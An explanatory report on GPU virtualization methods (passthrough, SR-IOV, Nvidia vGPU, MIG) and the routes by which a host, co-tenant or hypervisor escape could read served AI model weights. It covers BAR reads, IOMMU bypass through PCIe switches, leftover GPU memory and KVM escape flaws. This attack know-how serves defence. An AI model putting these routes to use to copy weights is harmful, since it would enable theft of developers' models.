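# GPU virtualization and trust in the host: passthrough, SR-IOV, Nvidia vGPU and Multi-Instance GPU

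## What is a virtualized GPU, and where are the weights while a model is served?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once. GPUs originally drew images, and most large AI models now run on them. A virtual machine is a computer that exists in software, with its own operating system, and one physical server can run many of them. A virtualized GPU is a GPU, or a share of one, that a virtual machine uses as if it were the machine's own.

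A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies them can run or retrain the model without its developer's consent. While a model is being served (used to answer users' requests), the GPU repeatedly reads the weights from its own memory, so a working copy stays there the whole time. The server often belongs to a different company from the one that owns the model. The safety of that copy depends on which parts of the server can access GPU memory.

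### The parts of the server

The host is the physical server and the software that controls it. Its central program, the hypervisor, runs the virtual machines and sets which memory and devices each can reach. A guest is a virtual machine, including the operating system and drivers inside it. Some operators run workloads without a hypervisor, in containers, which are groups of processes that share the host's operating system. In that case, the operating system alone keeps the containers apart.

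An operating system controls a GPU through the GPU driver, which allocates GPU memory, loads programs and queues work. The driver with full control of the card runs in the guest in some arrangements and on the host in others.

GPU firmware is the vendor's software that runs on small processors inside the GPU. Much of it is undocumented. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) inferred how it works on Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU, by intercepting traffic between the driver and the card and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. The GPU System Processor is the most important of these processors for control, since it handles initialization and resource management. Its firmware comes with the driver, and on the H100 a separate security processor checks Nvidia's signature before the firmware runs.

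Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which GPU page tables translate into physical locations in GPU memory. Software that can write the page tables can therefore give one program access to another program's memory, or revoke that access.

The main processor (CPU) and the GPU usually communicate over PCIe, the standard link for cards inside a server. A base address register (BAR) defines a window of addresses through which the CPU can reach the card. Nvidia cards have several BARs. According to *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU*, documentation from the envytools project, which reverse-engineers Nvidia hardware, BAR0 covers the control registers and BAR1 gives access to the card's own memory. Checkmk's *Check manual page of nvidia_smi_memory_util*, the manual page for a GPU monitoring tool, lists both the CPU and third-party devices as possible users of BAR1.

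Traffic in the other direction mostly uses direct memory access (DMA), a fast method in which a device reads or writes main memory without the CPU copying the data. *VFIO*, the Linux kernel documentation on the framework for handing devices to virtual machines, ranks DMA as by far the most critical thing to control, since a device with free access to main memory can read or corrupt anything there. A hardware component called the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of main memory each device can reach, but it does not stop a CPU from reading GPU memory through a BAR.

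### From the disk to GPU memory

Suppose a developer stores a weight file on an encrypted disk and loads it in a guest that has a GPU. If the guest holds the key, the host handles only ciphertext when it passes the file to the guest. If the cloud provider's storage service holds the key, the encryption protects the file if the disk is stolen but hardly protects it from the provider.

The guest then decrypts the file into its main memory, and the weights are in plaintext from this point on. The guest's operating system also keeps the disk key in memory in plaintext while the disk is in use. The guest's main memory is ordinary physical memory on the host that the hypervisor has allocated to the guest.

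Next the driver sets up a transfer, and the GPU's copy engines fetch the weights by DMA across PCIe. This traffic is normally unencrypted. Gu and colleagues cite two demonstrations, from 2020 and 2021, in which researchers reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses. Such attacks need equipment attached to the machine, so the threat comes more from whoever controls the building than from host software.

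While a model is served, its weights are in GPU memory, which on data center cards is in the same package as the processor. The GPU's compute units read the weights through a cache (VG and PS, 2025, *GPU-Virt-Bench*). The compute units need the unencrypted values, so the weights must stay in plaintext in GPU memory for as long as the model runs. Even Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which encrypts data crossing PCIe, keeps the weights in plaintext inside the GPU and relies on hardware barriers to block the host's access.

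The guest can discard its main-memory copy of the weights once loading has finished, but the plaintext stays in GPU memory for days or weeks. A defense that covers only storage and transfer therefore doesn't address most of the exposure.

### How host software can reach the weights

The simplest way to get the weights is through the guest's main memory, without involving the GPU. The hypervisor assigned that memory and can read it unless confidential computing is in use. An attacker can find the weights there while the model is loading, and may later still find the disk key, which decrypts the weights file.

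A second route is through the GPU's BARs. Gu and colleagues write that, without confidential mode, system administrators on the host can use them to freely read and modify both the GPU's registers and its device memory. They tested register reads on an H100, using a host program that read all 16 MB of BAR0 in four-byte steps, or about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads (about 333,000) returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned error codes. The scan did not read the weights, which are in device memory. Someone who copied the weights through the BARs would get raw pages and would have to work out which layer each belonged to, which is probably tedious but not hard for anyone who knows the model's general design.

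Host software can also redirect DMA. The host fills in the tables that the IOMMU enforces, so a malicious host can give a network card or another GPU access to a guest's memory and let that device copy the weights out. A careless host can expose memory in a similar way by using a Linux mode, labeled unsafe in the kernel documentation, that gives programs control of a device with no IOMMU protection. The device's DMA can then reach memory far outside the program's own.

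If the host runs a driver that manages the GPU, the host has a fourth way to read a guest's GPU memory. The driver can use the GPU page tables to map that memory into its own address space, then run an ordinary GPU program to read the contents. If the only driver runs inside the guest, the host would first have to take the GPU back from the guest.

Finally, the host can change what runs on the card or how it is configured. According to Gu and colleagues, a hostile host can flash the card's boot firmware, update its other firmware, detach and reattach a GPU, and move it from one guest to another. Some of this is possible without the host's operating system, through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board that administrators use for remote maintenance. Signature checks make it hard to install firmware that Nvidia did not produce, but they don't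 protect against flaws in Nvidia's own firmware.

### Trusted for what, and against whom?

In computer security, a component is "trusted" for a property if the property fails when the component is malicious or broken. The term doesn't imply that the component is trustworthy. The IOMMU, for instance, is trusted to keep other devices out of a guest's memory. The property of most interest here is confidentiality, meaning that nobody outside the guest learns the weights. Integrity matters too, because someone who can write to the weights can change how a model behaves without stealing it. Availability can't be guaranteed against the host, whose operator can switch the machine off at any time, so Gu and colleagues leave it out of their threat model.

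For most of the history of virtualization, guests trusted the hypervisor for everything. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the traditional Linux threat model as covering attackers in ordinary programs and a limited set of outsiders who come in through the network or through ports such as USB. That model does not treat the hypervisor as an attacker. When developers proposed a guest kernel that no longer trusted the hypervisor, one participant on the Linux Kernel Mailing List called this "a very funny threat model" and asked how realistic it was, given all the other ways a hypervisor can interfere with a guest. Another replied that early attempts had been easy to defeat, but that newer processors leave the hypervisor much less to interfere with.

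Three adversaries need separate treatment, because a defense against one may be worthless against another.

A co-tenant on the same GPU is another customer who rents a different share of the card. This adversary can run its own programs on the chip and may share the chip's caches, the chip's firmware and the host's GPU driver with the victim. By design, it can't use any of the host's routes, so it needs a flaw in the partition, data left unerased in reassigned memory, or a side channel, which is a leak through timing or some other by-product of shared hardware.

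For a co-tenant that shares the host but not the GPU, the best routes of attack are a flaw in the hypervisor, a device that can bypass the IOMMU, or a link that joins several GPUs. Some bridges let two devices exchange data without the traffic reaching the IOMMU, so Linux assigns devices in groups that it can isolate as a whole.

A malicious or compromised host can use every route described in the previous section. The threat may come from a dishonest administrator, an intruder with an administrator's password, or a tampered driver. It may also come from a co-tenant, since a customer who breaks out of a guest and takes over the hypervisor can do whatever the hypervisor could. Against a determined co-tenant, partitions inside the GPU are therefore only as secure as the host software around them.

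The guest is trusted under every arrangement. It handles the weights in plaintext and sends the GPU its instructions, so an intruder in the guest doesn't need to attack the GPU.

### Which models fit in a share of a GPU

A model's size determines which of these adversaries it could be exposed to. Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) takes up 140 GB. Data center GPUs have between 40 and 180 GB of memory, according to Red Hat's *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*. The model fits on one of the largest cards, but it needs two 80 GB H100s, which together leave 20 GB for everything else. Compressing the weights to 1 byte each, as is common, shrinks the model to 70 GB, which just fits on one H100.

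The table applies the same arithmetic to actual shares of hardware. The A100 sizes come from NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning*, the 8 GB share from NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, and the eight-GPU server is the one Gu and colleagues used.

| Hardware | GPU memory | Most parameters at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest hardware partition of a 40 GB A100 | 5.3 GB | 2.7 billion |
| One of up to 12 shares of an RTX Pro 6000 | 8 GB | 4 billion |
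| Larger partition of the same A100, two per card | 21 GB | 10.6 billion |
| One whole H100 | 80 GB | 40 billion |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 320 billion |

These are upper limits, because a language model also needs memory for a cache of the text it is working on, and the cache grows as the model writes.

Another tenant on the same GPU is therefore a threat mainly to small models. A model that fills several GPUs will seldom share any of them with another tenant, so its developer's main concerns are the host and the links between the GPUs.

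### The four ways to give a guest a GPU

Passthrough assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine, whose own driver runs the card. SR-IOV (single-root input/output virtualization) is a PCIe standard that lets one device appear as several, each of which the hypervisor can assign to a different virtual machine. AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* describes its use for sharing AMD GPUs. With Nvidia vGPU, host software called the vGPU Manager divides a card among virtual machines and reserves a fixed amount of GPU memory for each, as Nvidia's *Overview* explains. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a hardware feature available on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, splits one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units, cache and memory.

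Operators combine these four technologies. On modern Nvidia hardware, an administrator creates each vGPU on one of the virtual devices that SR-IOV provides, following the procedure in Red Hat's *Managing GPU devices in virtual machines*. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization* lists cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and later generations as supporting SR-IOV, while older cards depend on host software to present the virtual devices. MIG works with containers on a server that has no hypervisor, inside a guest that has the whole card by passthrough, or underneath vGPU, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Configurations*.

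The RTX Pro 6000 in the table can combine MIG and vGPU. An administrator can split the card into four MIG instances and place up to three 8 GB vGPUs on each, for a total of 12 virtual machines. When all 12 are running, MIG hardware separates each guest from nine of the others. The remaining two take turns with it on the same compute units, and it relies on vGPU's controls for isolation from them.

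## What can the host still see when a whole GPU is passed through to one virtual machine?

Passthrough gives one guest an entire card, so no other tenant runs anything on that GPU while the guest has it. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (Belkhiri and Dagenais, 2024) credits the method with near-native speed and names Google Cloud as a provider that uses it. However, guests can't share the card, and the operator can't move a running guest to another server. The guest's own driver controls the GPU, but the host still controls the memory, addresses and wiring around it, which is enough to read the weights.

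### How Linux hands over a card

Linux hands over the GPU through a framework called VFIO. An administrator detaches the GPU from the host's ordinary driver and attaches a small replacement, vfio-pci, which can hand a device to a program but can't run GPU work. A program on the host, commonly QEMU, then builds the virtual machine and opens the card through VFIO. Linux kernel documentation describes the resulting virtual machine, from the host's side, as a device driver running as an ordinary program.

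A guest's memory addresses start at zero, but the hypervisor has scattered the real pages around the host's main memory. To make DMA work, QEMU uses VFIO to fill the card's IOMMU table with the same address translation that the guest's memory uses. In an example from Williamson's slides for the 2011 KVM Forum, a device writes to guest address 0x1000 and the IOMMU sends the write to host address 0x12345000. The card and the guest's driver can therefore both use guest addresses. If the driver supplies an address that has no entry in the table, the IOMMU blocks the transfer. The host also has to keep the guest's pages at the same physical addresses, since the GPU may access them at any moment.

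QEMU then maps the card's BARs, and the hypervisor adds those addresses to the guest's page tables. When the guest's driver writes to a control register, the write goes from the CPU to the card, bypassing the hypervisor. This accounts for much of the speed. It also means the hypervisor neither sees nor filters most of the guest's commands to the card.

The host keeps control of configuration space and interrupts. Configuration space is a small set of standard registers that an operating system uses to discover a device and place its BARs. A guest with free access to these registers could move a BAR onto addresses that belong to another device, so VFIO passes some registers through and emulates others. Interrupts are the signals a card uses to get the CPU's attention. On PCIe, an interrupt is itself a small DMA write to a special address, so an unrestricted device could forge one meant for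 the host. Interrupt remapping hardware checks each signal, and the host then delivers it to the guest.

Finally, the guest boots and loads the vendor's GPU driver. The driver supplies the firmware for the GPU System Processor, sets up the GPU page tables and copies the weights to the GPU, as it would on a machine with no hypervisor.

### What the host no longer controls, and what it does

The main component that passthrough removes from the host is the GPU driver. When tenants share a card, that driver is a large body of privileged code that handles requests from all of them and can write the page tables that isolate them from each other. With passthrough, each guest runs its own copy of the driver, so a program that exploits a flaw in it can take over that guest but needs a second flaw elsewhere to go further. The host also loses its easiest way to access GPU memory, which was to have its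 own driver map a tenant's pages.

The remaining components are less specific to GPUs, but any of them can expose the weights.

| Host component | Its job under passthrough | What happens to the weights if it is malicious or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and QEMU | Hold the guest's memory and open the card | They can read guest memory and the card's BARs |
| IOMMU tables | Confine each device's DMA | Another device can copy weights out of guest memory |
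| PCIe switches and their settings | Route traffic between devices | A neighbor's device may reach GPU memory directly |
| Boot firmware | Supplies the list of IOMMUs and the devices behind each | Linux may leave a device unconfined |
| Baseboard management controller | Remote maintenance | It can change firmware before the guest starts |
| Host GPU driver | None | Nothing, while the guest has the card |

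A host administrator can read the guest's main memory without an exploit. QEMU is a process on the host and the guest's memory is part of that process, so the administrator can inspect it with ordinary debugging tools.

The BARs are nearly as accessible. VFIO gives QEMU a file through which it can read, write or map each of the card's address regions, and the guest's own mappings come from that same file. QEMU therefore keeps its access to the card after passing it to the guest. On Nvidia cards, BAR1 shows GPU memory through page tables set up by the guest's driver, so the host may see only part of the memory until it changes a setting through the control registers. Gu and colleagues still consider this kind of access possible when confidential mode is off.

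Slow reads are unlikely to keep the host from copying the GPU's memory. If the CPU reads four bytes at a time and each read takes a microsecond, roughly one round trip over PCIe, copying all 80 GB of an H100 would take about five and a half hours. Wider reads or a second device using DMA would be faster. A served model usually stays loaded for far longer than five and a half hours, and the guest has no record of the host's reads.

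### When devices can reach each other

Besides the host, another tenant with its own passed-through device on the same server could be a threat. The IOMMU is supposed to block attacks from that device, but it can only check traffic that reaches it.

Every PCIe request carries an identifier for the device that sent it, which the IOMMU uses to choose a translation table. Alex Williamson's *iommu groups inside and out* (2014), a blog post by VFIO's maintainer, explains how a request can bypass the IOMMU. Several devices often sit below one PCIe switch, and the switch may send a request straight from one of its ports to another. In Williamson's example, a guest's network card tries to write to a guest memory address. If the host has a disk controller at the same numerical address, the switch may deliver the write to the disk controller before the IOMMU translates the address.

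For weights, the relevant case replaces the disk controller in Williamson's example with a GPU. The GPU's BAR1 occupies a range of addresses on the same PCIe fabric. If the switch allows direct traffic, a malicious guest could point its own network card or GPU at that range and read a neighbor's GPU memory. The attack doesn't require a hypervisor bug and could work even if the IOMMU tables are correct.

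PCIe switches and other devices can include a set of features called access control services (ACS). With the right ones turned on, a port rejects requests that carry a false sender identifier and redirects device-to-device traffic upward so that the IOMMU can check it. Hardware often lacks these features. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* advises assuming that devices can reach each other unless every level between the device and the IOMMU supports ACS.

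Linux builds its IOMMU groups on that assumption. A group is the smallest set of devices that the IOMMU can tell apart from all others and that can't exchange unchecked traffic with anything outside it. VFIO doesn't give a guest access to a device while a host driver is still using another device in the group. The other devices can either go to the same guest or stay unused.

The kernel can't always determine from the hardware whether two devices are isolated, so it sometimes relies on information from the vendor. One reader of Williamson's blog had two similar Dell servers with Intel network cards. Red Hat's Linux put each port of the card in its own group, while Ubuntu put both ports in one group. Williamson replied that Red Hat had confirmed with Intel that the ports were isolated and had added an exception to its kernel, which Ubuntu's kernel lacked.

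Some users apply an unofficial kernel patch that splits up inconveniently large groups by making Linux treat devices as isolated whether or not they are. Williamson notes that this often appears to work, and that misdirected transfers may be too rare for anyone to connect them with the patch. That risk is tolerable for a hobbyist with one guest, but the patch is a bad idea on a server rented to strangers, because an attacker would try to cause misdirected transfers deliberately.

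Official kernels have made mistakes here too. In September 2025, Jason Gunthorpe of Nvidia (2025) proposed 11 patches in *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS*. One was meant to compute the groups correctly for PCIe switches. According to the patch notes, two devices belong in the same group if one can send traffic to the other. Data center GPUs often sit behind such switches, so the correction is relevant to the servers on which people run large models.

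Performance pulls the other way. GPUs and network cards exchange data fastest when the switch connects them directly, and ACS forces that traffic on a detour toward the CPU. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide for NCCL, its library for communication among GPUs, advises turning ACS off on servers without virtualization. It also warns that virtual machines need ACS on. An operator that moves servers between the two uses could easily carry the wrong setting over, and everything would still work, only faster. (NVLink, Nvidia's separate link between GPUs, bypasses PCIe altogether and needs its own controls.)

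For virtual machines, the same guide recommends address translation services (ATS) on the network card. With ATS, a device requests a translation from the IOMMU in advance and stores it. The device then marks its later requests as already translated, so switches can send them by the short route. The IOMMU normally lets marked requests through without checking them against its tables again.

ATS therefore moves part of the enforcement into the device. A correctly working device uses only addresses it received from the IOMMU, but one with malicious firmware could mark any address as translated and read the main memory of any guest on the host. The host also has to make the device discard stored translations whenever it takes memory away from a guest, or the device could keep using pages that have since been reassigned. For these reasons, Linux leaves ATS off for devices it marks as untrusted,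 such as those on external ports. ACS includes an option for a port to block requests marked as translated, but using it loses the speed that ATS was supposed to provide.

This doesn't let an ordinary tenant easily attack through ATS, because the GPU's hardware and signed firmware control how the card marks its requests. But it does mean that every guest on the server, including those with no GPU, depends on the integrity of that firmware.

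### What the next tenant may find

When a guest shuts down, the host takes the GPU back and later assigns it to another guest. Unless something clears the GPU's memory or cuts its power before then, the first guest's model weights may still be there for the next guest to read.

Within a single operating system, the GPU driver normally wipes memory before giving it to a different program. This works because ordinary programs can't replace the driver. A passthrough tenant has full control of its own guest, so it can replace the driver, and Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver. A tenant looking for leftover data could modify that code to skip the wipe, so the memory has to be cleared before the new guest gets the card.

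The obvious time to clear a GPU's memory is when the device is reset. VFIO offers a reset command, and Linux can carry it out in several ways, from resetting a single function of a device to resetting everything on a bus. The PCIe specification requires that a function-level reset leave behind no software-readable state that might contain secrets from earlier use. Whether a particular GPU wipes tens of gigabytes of memory to comply depends on the model and its firmware. Some of AMD's consumer cards didn't even recover from a reset until the host rebooted.

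The best direct evidence on this comes from an old paper, *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, 2014), which tested what remained in GPU memory under passthrough. In some setups, an attacker who started a virtual machine on the same GPU after the victim's could recover the victim's data. In others, the memory was zeroed, but only because error-correcting codes need it to start from known values. Those cards are many generations out of date, so the results may not apply to an H100. But a developer still can't assume that a GPU's memory is cleared when the GPU is reassigned, and needs the provider to state when the wipe happens and what performs it.

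Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, the best-known case of leftover GPU data, in January 2024. The leak came from local memory, a small, fast store that threads on a compute unit share while they work on one task. On affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, nothing cleared this memory between programs, so an attacker's program could read whatever the previous one had left. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a program, or about 181 MB per query to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers used this data to reconstruct the model's answers to another user.

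Sorensen and Khlaaf already had the model's weights, because the victim was running an open model, and they used them to turn the leaked intermediate values back into text. Their attack also needed the attacker and the victim to run programs on the same GPU during the same period, which passthrough rules out. They found no leak on the Nvidia GPUs they tested.

The vendors' fixes were uneven. Apple fixed the problem in its A17 and M3 processors, Imagination changed its driver software, and Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices. AMD announced an optional mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running in parallel. An administrator has to turn that mode on, so an AMD server may still be vulnerable. Resetting a GPU used for passthrough should therefore clear its registers, caches and local memory as well as its main memory. A provider that wipes only main memory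 may leave data behind, though the smaller stores hold far too little for a whole model.

Firmware is harder to clean up than memory. The hypervisor doesn't filter the guest's writes to the card's control registers, so a tenant can try to update the boot firmware in the card's flash chip, which keeps its contents through resets and power cuts. Signature checks should stop a tenant from installing its own firmware, so an attacker would more likely exploit a flaw in the checks or install an older signed version with a known vulnerability. The GPU System Processor's firmware is less of a worry because each guest's driver loads a fresh copy.

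There is no public case of a tenant leaving malicious firmware on a cloud GPU, but in 2019 the security firm Eclypsium showed that a provider can miss a similar change to a server. Its researchers rented a whole physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller, and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling that firmware between customers, even when the controller already reported a current version. For the same assurance with GPUs, a provider has to reinstall or verify the card's firmware between customers, preferably by a method the previous tenant couldn't have tampered with.

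### When another guest breaks out

A co-tenant on the same host can bypass all of these devices if it finds a flaw in the hypervisor. Such a flaw turned up in November 2026 in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security used it to read about 127 GB of a server's main memory from inside Terra's own guest on the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026).

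The flaw, CVE-2026-99312, affects only hosts that have AMD processors and allow nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. KVM confines each guest with a nested page table, which translates the guest's addresses into real ones. The processor finds this table through a pointer. It uses a different pointer while an inner virtual machine runs, and KVM is supposed to restore the outer guest's pointer afterward. When a particular reset signal stopped the inner machine, KVM skipped that step, so the outer guest resumed with a pointer to memory that the kernel had already freed.

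The kernel could later reuse the freed page as a new bottom-level table in the guest's address translation, with entries pointing to the guest's ordinary memory. The processor, still following the old pointer, treated this page as the top level of the table. It therefore read one of the guest's ordinary pages as a higher level of the table. The guest could write to that page, so it could forge an entry pointing to any physical page on the host.

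On DigitalOcean's server, the researchers mapped host memory read-only and recognized it by the host kernel's version string. They tested writing on their own server, which had no other customers. The guest changed 32 bytes in the host kernel's memory, and a monitoring module in that kernel confirmed the change. Both tests started with administrator rights inside the guest, which every customer who rents a virtual machine has.

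Nested virtualization is on by default, according to the kernel security team's record quoted in KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*, so an operator who never thought about the setting may well have been exposed. However, many of the cloud providers that Terra surveyed hadn't enabled it on AMD hosts.

Organizations disagreed about the severity. The kernel's security team scored the flaw at 8.8 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Red Hat's preliminary rating was 5.6, or "Moderate", and according to The Hacker News it counted only denial of service. KBY Technologies says Red Hat's assessment differs mainly in treating the attack as harder to carry out. Under the standard scoring formula, that change alone would lower 8.8 by only about a point, so Red Hat must also have assumed a smaller impact. Ubuntu gave the flaw high priority, and DigitalOcean treated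 it as critical. The researchers had already read a live host's memory, so it is hard to defend counting only denial of service for any server that strangers share. The lower scores make more sense for a company that controls every guest on its hosts.

The KVM maintainers heard about the flaw on October 21 and merged a fix on November 2. Fixed kernels followed on November 17, the day before Terra published. The fix makes KVM reset its memory-management state on every such signal. DigitalOcean patched its running hosts without customers having to do anything. Debian's stable releases were still vulnerable when KBY Technologies checked on November 21, though operators could protect themselves by turning off nested virtualization. Nobody has reported an attack outside research, but this is only mildly reassuring because there is no guidance for detecting past attacks. The error had been in the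 kernel for almost four years and came from a patch for an earlier security flaw.

The harm to a neighbor who is serving a model depends on how far the attacker gets. An attacker who can read main memory can copy the weights if the victim's guest is loading them or has kept a copy there, and may also find a disk key. A window of 127 GB is big enough for a model with 70 billion parameters at 1 byte each, but not at 2. A search of main memory would not find weights that exist only in GPU memory. The flaw might still expose them, because a card's BARs also have physical addresses and a forged table entry could in principle point to one, but the researchers reported no such test. Writing to the host kernel is worse because it can lead to control of the host, which gives the attacker every route that a malicious administrator has.

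CVE-2026-99312 was at least the fifth flaw of this kind to become public in five months:

- In July, Kim (2026), in *Januscape*, described a flaw in KVM that affected both Intel and AMD hosts and let a guest corrupt the host kernel's page tables.
- In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported Zapscape, also Kim's discovery, which allowed a guest to run commands on the host with full privileges.
- September brought a flaw on hosts with ARM processors that could expose the host kernel's memory, according to The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026).
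- In October, Yibelo, in *PwnEscape*, described an escape through the Linux networking code, found within three days in response to a $1 million hacking challenge from the cloud company Vercel.

Like the November flaw, the flaws from July, August and September all depend on nested virtualization. A GPU host can therefore turn it off as a precaution with little loss, since a guest that serves a model seldom needs virtual machines of its own. This doesn't protect against every flaw, because PwnEscape lay outside KVM, in code that handles the guests' network traffic. The attack read host memory in Vercel's live service, but according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), the researchers ran code on the host only in their own laboratory.

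Such escapes used to be rarer, or at least people seldom published them. LWN's *An EPYC escape* (2021) covers a KVM breakout on AMD processors described by Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero, who believed it was the first public account of one that didn't rely on a bug in a supporting program such as QEMU.

How much this matters to a developer depends on who else is using the server. A guest with one of eight passed-through GPUs may share the server with seven other guests, and a hypervisor flaw could let any of them read its model weights. If a guest takes all eight GPUs, it usually has the server to itself, so the main concern is the provider's own administrators and software.

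## What does SR-IOV hand to the hardware, and what stays with the host driver?

Passthrough can't divide a GPU, so a customer with a small model has to rent a whole card. Older ways of sharing a card sent every request through host software. With Intel's GVT-g, which Belkhiri and Dagenais studied, a guest's GPU work went into a queue on the host, and the host's graphics driver forwarded it to the card. SR-IOV removes that step by letting each guest send its commands directly to its own share of the hardware. The host driver still creates, sizes, schedules and resets the shares, and on some cards it can also copy their entire contents.

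### One card with several PCIe identities

An SR-IOV card has one physical function, the full device that the host controls, and several virtual functions, restricted copies for guests. SR-IOV is off by default, according to the Linux kernel's *PCI Express I/O Virtualization Howto* (2009), and while it is off the card behaves like any other PCIe device. When the host driver turns on virtual functions, Linux treats each one like a newly plugged-in card. Each has its own configuration space and its own range of register addresses, so VFIO can give it to a guest much as it would a whole GPU.

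Each virtual function also has its own routing ID, the 16-bit number that identifies the sender of a PCIe request. Linux code by Zhao (2009) computes it from the physical function's ID:

ID of virtual function *n* = ID of the physical function + offset + *n* × stride

Here *n* starts at zero, and the card supplies the offset and the stride. If the physical function has the ID 0x3b00 and both values are 1, the first three virtual functions have the IDs 0x3b01, 0x3b02 and 0x3b03.

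These IDs let the IOMMU confine each guest separately. Suppose two guests each have a virtual function on the same GPU, and both drivers tell the card to fetch data from guest address 0x1000. The card labels the two requests with different IDs, so the IOMMU looks up the address in a different table for each request and sends them to different parts of the host's memory. If both requests had the same ID, the IOMMU would have to give both guests access to the same memory.

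The card writes the labels, so the IOMMU depends on the GPU's hardware and firmware to get them right. The same copy engine may work for A and then for B. If it labeled one of B's requests with A's ID, the IOMMU would use A's table, and B could read A's main memory.

### What the standard leaves to the vendor

The IOMMU checks only requests that leave the card. When a compute unit reads weights from the GPU's own memory, the request never crosses PCIe, so neither the routing ID nor the IOMMU affects it. The SR-IOV standard doesn't specify how a GPU should divide its memory, caches or compute time among virtual functions.

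This gap matters less for network cards, which also use SR-IOV widely, because a packet usually passes through the card in a fraction of a second. A GPU may hold the same weights for weeks. The vendor has to decide where each guest's memory begins and ends, and what enforces the boundary. It also has to decide whether guests run side by side on different compute units or take turns on the same ones, and what to clear between turns. Two GPUs can therefore both comply with SR-IOV and offer very different isolation. (Nvidia's recent cards have virtual functions too, but its vGPU product adds a good deal of host software.)

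### AMD Instinct

AMD supports SR-IOV on its Instinct data center cards from the MI210X to the MI355X, and on the Radeon PRO V710. On Linux, the host driver is a kernel module called GIM (GPU-IOV Module), and the guest runs AMD's ROCm driver. According to the *GIM* readme, the module initializes the card, sets up virtual functions, schedules the switches between them, detects hangs and resets individual virtual functions.

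Each virtual function gets a range of the card's memory. In the host's management library, AMD describes the range by its offset from the start of GPU memory and a size of at least 256 MB. The hardware presumably adds the offset to each address the guest uses and rejects any address beyond the end of the range. The guest's driver can then manage its own page tables without being able to reach another virtual function's memory, as long as the host driver sets ranges that don't overlap.

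Cards divide compute time differently. On the V710, guests take turns. AMD's *GPU Partitioning* gives a theoretical maximum of 31 virtual functions, though the practical limit is lower. It also describes two scheduling options, equal time slices or slices that vary with each guest's workload. Every switch has to save one guest's state and load another's. If a switch did not clear local memory, the next guest might read the previous guest's data, as in the LeftoverLocals attack.

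The MI300 series can also divide its compute units spatially. An MI300X has eight compute chiplets with 38 compute units each, and AMD's *GPU partitioning* lists four ways to group the chiplets. The last two columns of the table are calculated assuming equal shares of the card's 192 GB of memory and 2 bytes per weight.

| Mode | Logical GPUs | Chiplets in each | Memory in each | Most parameters in each |
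|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPX | 1 | 8 | 192 GB | 96 billion |
| DPX | 2 | 4 | 96 GB | 48 billion |
| QPX | 4 | 2 | 48 GB | 24 billion |
| CPX | 8 | 1 | 24 GB | 12 billion |

A partition mode alone doesn't protect one customer from another. On a server without a hypervisor, a single driver controls all the logical GPUs, and users depend on that driver to keep each user's memory separate. To isolate guests, the host has to give each partition its own virtual function, with its own routing ID and memory range.

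AMD's hardware can do more in this respect than its software releases have supported. AMD's *GIM 8.0.0.K Release Note*, from April 2025, lists one virtual function per MI300X. In its July 2026 guide for VMware's ESXi hypervisor, AMD (2026) rules out sharing an MI350X or MI355X among guests. It supports only a single Linux guest that owns all eight GPUs in the server, with one virtual function per card. AMD intends to support more in later releases. Keeping cards whole also helps performance, because the fast links between AMD's GPUs work only when each card has a single virtual function.

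SR-IOV in these releases is therefore close to passthrough with a host driver added. No other user runs code on the victim's GPU, which removes the most obvious threat from sharing, but the developer still has to trust the host driver.

### Intel's data center GPUs

Few developers serve large models on Intel's data center GPUs, but Intel's host driver, Xe, is part of Linux, so anyone can inspect how it works. Wajdeczko, in *drm/xe/pf*, lists what the driver must provide before a virtual function can run, including GPU memory, identifiers for queuing work, scheduling settings, and part of a global address space. The driver excludes these resources from its own use and reports the allocation to the GuC, a microcontroller on the GPU. When a guest starts, its driver gets most of these details from the GuC's firmware.

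Intel protects GPU memory with two stages of translation. The guest's driver fills in ordinary GPU page tables, which translate a program's virtual address into an offset within the guest's share of GPU memory. The hardware then uses the Local Memory Translation Table to translate that offset into a real location on the card. According to Linux kernel source code (2023), the root of this table has one entry for each virtual function, and only the host driver sets up the table. A guest can write anything in its own page tables, but it can't reach a location on the card that the host driver hasn't mapped for it.

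This resembles the nested page tables that a hypervisor uses for main memory, and it has similar weak points. The tables are in GPU memory, so a guest that managed to write to them could map its neighbors' weights. The GPU also caches translations, so to remove a guest's memory, the driver marks the guest's root entry as invalid and has the GuC flush the cache. In version 6.19 of the code, the driver frees the old tables even if the flush reports an error. Isolation between an old tenant and a new one therefore depends partly on the firmware completing the flush.

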